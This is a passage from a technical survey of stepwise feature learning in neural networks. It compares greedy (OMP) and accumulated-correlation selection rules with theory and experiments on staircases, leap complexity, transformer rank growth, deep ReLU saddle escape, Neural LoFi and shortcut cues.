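The weight on $x_2$ starts growing later because its gradient is proportional to $w_1$. If the output weights are uniform between −1 and 1, the network's coefficients for $x_1$ and $x_1x_2$ grow as $t/6$ and $t^3/40$. At $t = 0.5$ these are 0.083 and 0.003. Abbe and colleagues proved that networks can learn staircases of this form with any nonzero coefficients, which includes this target. The theorem guarantees a small final error but not the order in which the terms are learned. In their simulation of a four-term staircase with equal coefficients and $d = 100$, however, the network learned the terms in order of increasing degree.

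The merged-staircase property is necessary in this setting and sufficient for almost every choice of coefficients. The exceptions come from symmetry. For example, the target $x_1 + x_2 + x_1x_3 + x_2x_4$ stays the same if $x_1$ is swapped with $x_2$ and $x_3$ with $x_4$. In the limit, each neuron's weights on $x_1$ and $x_2$ therefore remain equal, as do those on $x_3$ and $x_4$, so the network can't separate $x_1x_3$, which is in the target, from $x_2x_3$, which isn't. OMP with a dictionary of products would break the ties arbitrarily and fit the target in four steps.

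### Leaps

Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, extended the analysis to targets that add several coordinates at once. The leap of a target is the smallest number $L$ for which some order of its terms adds at most $L$ new coordinates at a time. Their conjecture is that SGD with a fresh example at each step needs about

$$d^{\max(L-1,\,1)}$$

steps, up to logarithmic factors, for almost all coefficients.

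Their informal derivation shows why degree matters so much. While a neuron learns a single term of degree $D$, each relevant weight $w$ grows at a rate proportional to $w^{D-1}$. A weight in a diagonal network of depth $D$ follows the same equation, so the degree of the term plays the role of depth. For $D \ge 3$, a weight that starts at $1/\sqrt{d}$ becomes large only when the step size times the number of steps reaches order $d^{D/2-1}$. The step size can be at most about $d^{-D/2}$, because otherwise sampling noise would overwhelm the small starting weights. Learning the term therefore takes on the order of $d^{D-1}$ steps.

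Under this rule, $x_1x_2$ alone has leap 2 and $0.5x_1 + x_1x_2$ has leap 1, but the predicted numbers of steps differ only by logarithmic factors. At higher degrees, adding terms can make the target much easier for the network to learn, even though the target becomes less sparse. Ignoring constants, the formula gives $10^{14}$ steps for a product of eight coordinates with $d = 100$. Adding the product of the first four coordinates to the target lowers this to about $10^6$, and adding every intermediate product lowers it to about 100.

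For a high-degree product, OMP needs few examples but an enormous dictionary. By the rough rule for random features, about 50 examples should be enough for it to identify a single product of eight coordinates out of 100. But the dictionary would need to contain about 186 billion such products, and a direct implementation would compute a correlation with each. The network doesn't list the candidates, and it can find the product with little computation only if simpler terms lead towards it.

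Abbe and colleagues illustrated the effect with $d = 100$, 300 neurons and a target whose four terms were the products of the first 1, 5, 9 and 14 coordinates. The terms add 1, 4, 4 and 5 new coordinates. The network learned them in that order, with long plateaus in between, in about $d$, $d^3$, $d^3$ and $d^4$ steps. All four terms had the same coefficient, so OMP's first selection would have been a four-way tie.

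The conjecture has been proved only for Gaussian inputs and certain nested terms, with the first layer trained before the second and the size of the weights limited. The simulations used ordinary training of both layers. For random-sign inputs, there is also a matching lower bound of order $d^L$ for algorithms that learn only from noisy averages over the data. This bound does not apply directly to SGD, which uses individual examples.

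### The feature ODE

The leap theory predicts how training time scales with dimension, but not the shape of a particular loss curve. Turnbull and colleagues proposed a small system of ordinary differential equations (ODEs) to predict that shape. They began with a simplified model that, like the original network, has a trainable linear map, a fixed nonlinear operation and a trainable output layer. Its nonlinear operation, however, generates all products of the transformed coordinates instead of applying an activation to each neuron separately.

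If the target has only a few terms, training this model reduces to one variable $a_i$ for each relevant coordinate and one variable $b$ for each term. With $z_i$ denoting a coordinate scaled to variance 1, the loss for the target $z_1 + z_1z_2$ is

$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac12\,(1 - c_1\, a_1 b_1)^2 + \tfrac12\,(1 - c_2\, a_1 a_2\, b_{12})^2 ,$$

and each variable follows gradient flow. The constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ depend on the activation and on the original variances of the coordinates. When those variances are small, terms of higher degree have smaller constants and the model learns them more slowly.

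The two terms share $a_1$, which is the main difference from a diagonal network on a list of products. Suppose every $a_i$ starts at 0.1 and $c_1$ is 0.1. Learning $z_1$ alone raises $a_1$ to about 3.2, which makes $b_{12}$ grow about 32 times as fast as before. In a diagonal network with uncorrelated features, learning one feature would not speed up learning another.

The equations also give approximate training times for targets with a single term. If $a_0$ is the starting value of each $a_i$, the times are

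$$\frac{1}{c_1}\ln\frac{2}{\sqrt{c_1}\,a_0} \quad \text{for } z_1, \qquad \frac{\pi}{2\,c_2\,a_0} \quad \text{for } z_1z_2 .$$

With $a_0 = 0.1$, $c_1 = 0.1$ and $c_2 = 0.01$, these are about 41 and 1,570. The ODE also predicts that, all else being equal, a product of two different coordinates takes $\sqrt2$ times as many steps as a squared term. Turnbull and colleagues confirmed this ratio in trained networks.

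Turnbull and colleagues tested the equations on two-layer networks with Gaussian inputs of unequal variance. The predicted loss curves closely matched the real ones for the linear and quadratic targets they plotted, and the formulas predicted training times well for many more targets. For staircases of one, two and three terms, the real loss curves roughly followed the predicted steps. They call the agreement surprising because they did not derive the ODE from the network through a rigorous series of approximations.

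The ODE has no individual neurons, so it cannot describe how they specialize. On the target $z_1 + z_1z_2$, neurons in the trained network developed clearly different weights, but the ODE still predicted the loss well. On other targets, specialization mattered more and the predictions were less accurate. So a model can reproduce the order and timing of the drops in loss without describing how the neurons produce them.

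## Deep nonlinear networks and transformers: what stepwise learning shows

Plateaus and sudden drops in the loss also appear in networks with many layers. Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, point to examples in convolutional networks, residual networks and vision transformers. These curves show that a network learns some things before others, but several selection rules can produce them.

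### Three rules, three staircases

In the earlier three-feature example, OMP adds the features in the order 1, 3, 2, and a diagonal network adds them in the order 1, 2, 3. A model could instead follow a spectral order, fitting the principal directions of the data one at a time, starting with the direction of largest variance. Each principal direction mixes several features, so such a model never selects an individual feature. The table gives the squared error after each step.

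| Rule | Start | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OMP | 1.28 | 0.28 | 0.12 | 0 |
| Accumulated correlation (L1) | 1.28 | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0 |
| Spectral order | 1.28 | 0.23 | 0.03 | 0 |

All three curves fall in three steps. Someone who knew the features could calculate the heights of the steps in advance and use them to tell the rules apart. A deep nonlinear network has no agreed list of features, so there are no predicted heights to compare with its loss curve.

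A staircase in the loss doesn't require depth, because in linear regression the error along each principal direction shrinks at its own rate. If two directions contribute equally to the loss and their rates are 1 and 0.001, half of the loss disappears by time 5, but 45% of the original loss remains at time 50. On a logarithmic time axis, the loss curve has a plateau between two drops.

### Gradual rank increase in transformers

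Each attention head in a transformer has four weight matrices. $W_K$ and $W_Q$ determine how strongly positions in the input influence one another, and $W_V$ and $W_O$ determine what information passes between them. The matrices affect the output only through the products $W_K W_Q^\top$ and $W_V W_O^\top$.

Boix-Adserà, Littwin and colleagues (2023) proved in *Transformers learn through gradual rank increase* that transformers learn in stages when the four weight matrices in each attention head are diagonal and the initial weights are small. Each diagonal entry of a matrix product is then the product of two weights, $u_i v_i$, as in a depth-2 diagonal network. The rest of the transformer can be any smooth function of these entries. As the initial weight size $\alpha$ goes to zero, each stage lasts a time proportional to $\ln(1/\alpha)$. At most one new entry becomes active in each stage,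 so at most one matrix product in one head increases in rank, by at most one.

The proof also gives the selection rule. Let $g_i$ be the rate at which the loss falls as $u_i v_i$ increases. With $g_i$ in place of the residual correlation, an entry becomes active when its accumulated $g_i$ reaches the same thresholds that Pesme and Flammarion found for linear diagonal networks. The theorem therefore supports accumulated correlation over OMP's rule for this simplified transformer.

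The theorem assumes that no two entries tie, that the active weights settle at strict local minima, and that small disturbances do not change where they settle. Boix-Adserà and colleagues checked these assumptions on a single diagonal head trained to imitate another, using 1,000 random sequences of ten 50-dimensional vectors. Stages were already visible at $\alpha = 0.01$. When they added noise to the active weights, training returned the weights to their earlier values. The theorem covers only the attention weights. It excludes the ReLU activation, which is not smooth, and losses such as cross-entropy, under which the weights may grow forever.

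Their larger experiments dropped these restrictions. They trained six-layer vision transformers on the image datasets CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a larger one on ImageNet, and the language model GPT-2 on Wikitext-103. All layers had full matrices, ordinary starting weights and a cross-entropy loss, and the main runs used Adam. Because random starting matrices already have high rank, they measured the change in each product since the start of training. Their measure was the stable rank,

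$$\frac{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}{\sigma_1^2},$$

where $\sigma_1$ is the largest singular value. It rose gradually during training and stayed low compared with that of the starting matrices. The increase was easier to see on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, smaller starting weights led to a lower final stable rank, and training with SGD instead of Adam gave similar results.

These measurements are weaker evidence about selection than the theorem. Stable rank can rise smoothly while several directions grow together, since singular values of 1 and 0.5 give a stable rank of 1.25. It can also rise in a one-layer linear model. Suppose the target has two equal singular values and the inputs vary ten times as much along one direction as along the other. The stable rank of the weights then climbs from 1.01 to 2, although the model has no product of weights and learns both directions from the start.

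The theorem's order also depends on each weight moving in proportion to its gradient, which does not hold under Adam. Adam's updates could still be low-rank, because if a gradient matrix has rank one, the matrix of its signs does too. The experiments are good evidence that low-rank change is common in transformers, but they do not show that transformers learn the strongest direction first or learn each direction only after the previous one.

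### The first escape in deep ReLU networks

A deep ReLU network initialised with small weights starts near a saddle where every weight is zero. *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (Bantzis, Simon and Jacot, 2025) studies how the network leaves this saddle. In a network with $L$ layers and no biases, doubling every weight multiplies the output by $2^L$, and this scaling is enough to analyse how the weights grow. The usual method of approximating the loss by a polynomial fails because the ReLU has a corner at zero.

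They define an escape direction as a set of relative weights that stays fixed while the overall size grows. In such a direction all layers have the same size $a$, and the definition implies

$$\frac{da}{dt} = s\, a^{L-1},$$

where $s$ is the escape speed. A weight in a diagonal network follows the same equation, with its residual correlation in place of $s$. For squared error, $s$ is the inner product between the target and the output of the network when every layer has size 1. The fastest escape direction therefore maximizes the correlation with the target over all networks of that size. This is OMP's first selection, applied to a dictionary of every function such a network can compute.

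However, OMP and the L1 rule make the same first selection, so even a perfect match would not be evidence for one over the other. Training may also miss the fastest direction, because finding it is NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer. Bantzis and colleagues only conjecture that very wide networks find it.

They proved that the fastest speed never decreases with depth, because extra layers of rank one can pass the signal along without loss. Deeper networks still take longer to escape from small weights, as deeper diagonal networks do. If every layer starts at size 0.01, escape takes about $100/s$ with three layers and $5{,}000/s$ with four, so a slightly higher speed makes little difference.

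Their main theorem concerns rank. In the fastest escape direction, the share of layer $\ell$'s squared singular values that lies outside the largest is at most

$$\frac{8c}{\sqrt{\ell} - c}, \qquad c = R\sqrt{2\ln R},$$

for layers with $\ell > c^2$. For squared error, $R$ is the size of the inputs times the size of the targets, divided by the fastest speed. Later layers are therefore closer to rank one. The bound is very loose at ordinary depths, since a share can never exceed 1 and the bound falls below 1 only when $\ell > 81c^2$. With $R = 2$, that means about layer 450.

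The first layers may need a rank above one. In one example, the data are eight evenly spaced points on a circle, labeled +1 and −1 in turn. If every layer of a three-layer network has rank one, the network can compute only what a single neuron can, and its best escape speed is 0.414. Bantzis and colleagues found a direction with speed 0.5 whose first layer has rank two. It combines four neurons into a function that is nonzero at only two opposite points. In their experiments, wider networks were more likely to exceed 0.414. The first feature to emerge can therefore be a combination of several neurons that grow together.

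They also trained a six-layer network on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and saw two plateaus, which were more distinct than in a four-layer network. After the first plateau, one singular value dominated in every layer, most clearly in layers 4 to 6, and a second emerged towards the end of training. They conjecture that later escapes raise the bottleneck rank, the smallest number of intermediate values through which the function can be computed. This would be a nonlinear counterpart of Greedy Low-Rank Learning, but their theory covers only the first escape.

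### One drop can contain several features

Rawal and DeWeese calculated how long the first plateau lasts for smooth activations that pass through zero with a positive slope, such as tanh. Their networks have one output and train by gradient flow on squared error. The first $r$ layers start at a small scale $\varepsilon$, while the others start at ordinary size. Up to constant factors, the escape time is

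$$\tau \sim \frac{1}{\Gamma} \times \begin{cases} 1 & r = 1 \\ \ln(1/\varepsilon) & r = 2 \\ \varepsilon^{-(r-2)} & r \ge 3 \end{cases} \qquad \Gamma = \big\|\mathbb{E}[y\,x]\big\| .$$

The number of small layers, not the total depth, determines how the escape time depends on $\varepsilon$. In a ten-layer network with two small layers, the escape time grows logarithmically as $\varepsilon$ shrinks, as in a depth-2 diagonal network. With four small layers, reducing $\varepsilon$ tenfold makes it a hundred times longer. After one constant was fitted on MNIST, predictions of the escape time were accurate at other scales and on CIFAR-10, and also held for SGD.

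The quantity $\Gamma$ measures only the linear correlation between the inputs and the target. For the earlier target $0.5x_1 + x_1x_2$, the vector $\mathbb{E}[yx]$ is $(0.5, 0, \dots)$, so the product contributes nothing to the first escape. This agrees with two-layer networks, which learn $x_1$ first. If $\Gamma$ is zero, as for $x_1x_2$ alone, the theory does not apply.

Their second result concerns selection when the target is a sum of several nonlinear features, $y = \sum_k \beta_k\, \sigma(v_k^\top x)$. The network is almost linear while its weights are small, so only the combined linear part of the target affects its growth. It therefore starts learning all the features together as it leaves the saddle. With uncorrelated inputs of variance 1, perpendicular unit vectors $v_k$ and strengths $\beta_k$ of 3, 2 and 1, the network's correlations with the three features grow in nearly the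 ratio 3:2:1. OMP with these features as its dictionary would select only the strongest in its first step and leave the other two at zero.

Features can also cancel. With such inputs, two equally strong features whose directions are 120 degrees apart give the same $\Gamma$ as either one alone, so the network takes just as long to escape. Across 18 combinations of input and target, $\Gamma$ predicted the escape time with an average error of 0.8%, compared with 49% for the sum of the separate features' strengths.

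The network can therefore learn several features during a single drop in the loss, so counting drops can undercount the features learned. The features grow together only in their linear parts and only during the first escape. Their nonlinear parts could still appear one at a time later. With several outputs, the correlation would be a matrix with several singular directions, which could also split learning into separate stages.

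### Neural Low-Degree Filtering

Dandi and colleagues replace training with an explicit selection procedure, Neural Low-Degree Filtering (Neural LoFi). Let $z(x)$ be the current representation of an input $x$, starting with $z(x) = x$. With the labels centred at zero, the procedure builds each layer as follows.

1. Compute the averages $\hat u = \frac1n \sum_j y_j z(x_j)$ and $\hat C = \frac1n \sum_j y_j\, z(x_j) z(x_j)^\top$ over the training examples.
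2. Keep the direction of $\hat u$ and the $k$ eigenvectors of $\hat C$ whose eigenvalues are largest in absolute value.
3. Project $z$ onto these directions.
4. Multiply the result by random weights and apply the activation to obtain the next representation.

After the last layer, a linear readout makes the prediction.

An eigenvector $v$ defines the feature $\varphi = v^\top z$, and its eigenvalue is the average of $y\varphi^2$. For the target $x_1x_2$ with independent inputs of mean 0 and variance 1, the leading features are proportional to $x_1 + x_2$ and $x_1 - x_2$, with eigenvalues 1 and −1. The difference between their squares is proportional to $x_1x_2$, so the next layer can compute the target from them. For $x_1x_2x_3$, both averages are zero with unlimited data, so the first layer gets no signal.

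The procedure follows from gradient descent under strong assumptions. Training must proceed one layer at a time, each layer must start from much smaller weights than the one before it, and the approximation holds only early in training. The weights of neuron $i$ are then approximately $e^{c_i \hat C t}$ times their starting value, where $c_i$ is random. Because $c_i$ can be positive or negative, a large negative eigenvalue of $\hat C$ can produce growth as fast as a large positive one, so the procedure ranks eigenvalues by absolute value.

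Within a layer, all $k$ directions come from one matrix computed with the original labels. This is not greedy selection in OMP's sense, because OMP recomputes the residual after every choice. It is closer to the baseline that ranks all features once by their initial correlation with the target. The eigenvectors are perpendicular, but the features they define can still overlap on the data, so the procedure may keep a feature that the others have made partly redundant. Later layers adapt to earlier ones through the new representation, but they also use the original labels. Dandi and colleagues suggest a version with several passes and residuals as future work.

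They compared Neural LoFi with gradient descent on a two-class version of CIFAR-10 (animals against vehicles). Neural LoFi matched or beat gradient descent on test error with little data or early in training, but gradient descent did better with more data and more steps. They also measured how much the leading eight directions in each hidden layer of a trained network overlapped with the directions Neural LoFi selects. When they trained four hidden layers one at a time, the overlap in each layer rose while that layer was being trained. These clean transitions disappeared when they trained all the layers together.

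Neural LoFi's layer-by-layer order therefore describes layerwise training much better than ordinary training. The comparison also used whole subspaces, which have no internal order, so it could not test whether gradient descent finds individual features in order of eigenvalue.

The procedure more directly predicts a different kind of order, based on how much data each feature needs. A feature becomes learnable once its correlation with the label exceeds the sampling noise. On CIFAR-10, individual eigenvectors became stable near the predicted sample sizes. On a synthetic target built in two stages from $d$ inputs, Neural LoFi began to succeed at about $d^{2.5}$ examples, while a method with fixed features would need at least about $d^4$. For $d = 100$, ignoring constants, that is 100,000 examples compared with 100 million.

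### Which examples and cues come first

Another way to study the order of learning is to record when a network first classifies each example correctly. Hacohen, Choshen and Weinshall (2019), in *Let's Agree to Agree*, found that networks learn examples in a similar order on many image benchmarks and one text benchmark. The agreement was strongest among networks with the same architecture. Different architectures learned the same examples first, and the more powerful ones could then learn more.

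The shared order depends on the data and the learning method. Hacohen and colleagues constructed synthetic datasets on which it disappears, and showed that other kinds of learning algorithm may follow a different order on the same real data. It is also an order of examples, not features. If one feature is enough to classify 80% of the examples correctly, any two methods that select it first will agree on those examples, whichever feature they select next, so this agreement would not distinguish OMP from an L1 method.

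Research on shortcuts bears more directly on features. A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but that the model should not rely on, such as the background of a photograph. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) separates a cue's predictivity, how well it predicts the label, from its availability, how strongly it appears in the input. The intended cue had a predictivity of 0.9. When the shortcut was equally predictive but more available, models relied more on the shortcut. When it was four times as available, they could rely more on it even if it was less predictive. ResNet-18, an image network, showed the same pattern when availability was the number of pixels an object covered.

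Feature scale alone could produce this preference. Suppose each cue takes the value $a$ or $-a$, and its sign matches a label of 1 or −1 with probability $p$. Its correlation with the label is then $a(2p - 1)$. An intended cue with $a = 1$ and $p = 0.9$ has a correlation of 0.8. A shortcut with $a = 4$ has a higher correlation whenever its $p$ is above 0.6. Both OMP on unscaled features and a diagonal network with equal starting weights would select such a shortcut first. If the features were scaled to equal size, OMP would select the more predictive cue. A preference for available features is therefore equally consistent with a greedy rule and an L1 rule.

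*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) instead links shortcuts to the order in which a network learns the eigenfunctions of its neural tangent kernel (NTK). The NTK describes networks that stay close to their starting weights and so behave like linear models with fixed features. These networks learn the kernel's top eigenfunctions fastest. In the experiments, shortcuts that correlated more strongly with the true label also had higher measured availability, so the two properties are hard to separate in practice.

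A test with two shortcuts used Waterbirds images, which show birds on land or water backgrounds, with the birds shrunk by 40%. Early in training, the network learned one shortcut faster than the true label and the other more slowly. The availability measure could not detect the slower one. A ranking that identifies the first cue can therefore miss a later one, and OMP and an L1 rule would differ on those later cues.

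### Networks grown one neuron at a time

Some networks are built greedily. *Growing axons* (Fokina and Oseledets, 2019) adds neurons one at a time, using a procedure modelled explicitly on OMP. The network starts with the inputs and a constant as its features. Each new neuron applies a ReLU to a weighted sum of all existing features, with weights chosen to align its output as closely as possible with the current residual. Least squares then refits the output coefficients of every neuron. The weights inside earlier neurons stay fixed, whereas Neuron Pursuit retrains the whole network after each addition.

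The dictionary grows along with the network, because each new neuron can serve as an input to the next. Each step requires solving a hard optimization problem, because the algorithm has to search over continuous weights, whereas OMP can check a finite list of features. Fokina and Oseledets found that this search takes more computation as the network grows.

Tests of the method used simple functions such as $x^2$, $\sqrt{x}$ and $\sin(20x)$. For $x^2$, a known construction with $m$ stages has an error of at most $2^{-2m-2}$, or about $2 \times 10^{-7}$ for ten stages. SGD on the same architecture from random weights reached an error of only about 0.1. With greedy growth, the error fell exponentially, as the theory predicts. Greedy growth was also much more accurate than direct training of the grown architecture, even with the best of 20 random starts.

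If ordinary training behaved like OMP, the two methods should have found similar neurons and reached similar errors. The gap is evidence that ordinary training did not behave like OMP here. But the gap may not be due to the selection rule alone, because direct training started from random weights of ordinary size and was sensitive to that choice. A fairer comparison would start the same architecture from very small weights and check whether its neurons emerge in the order the greedy method adds them.
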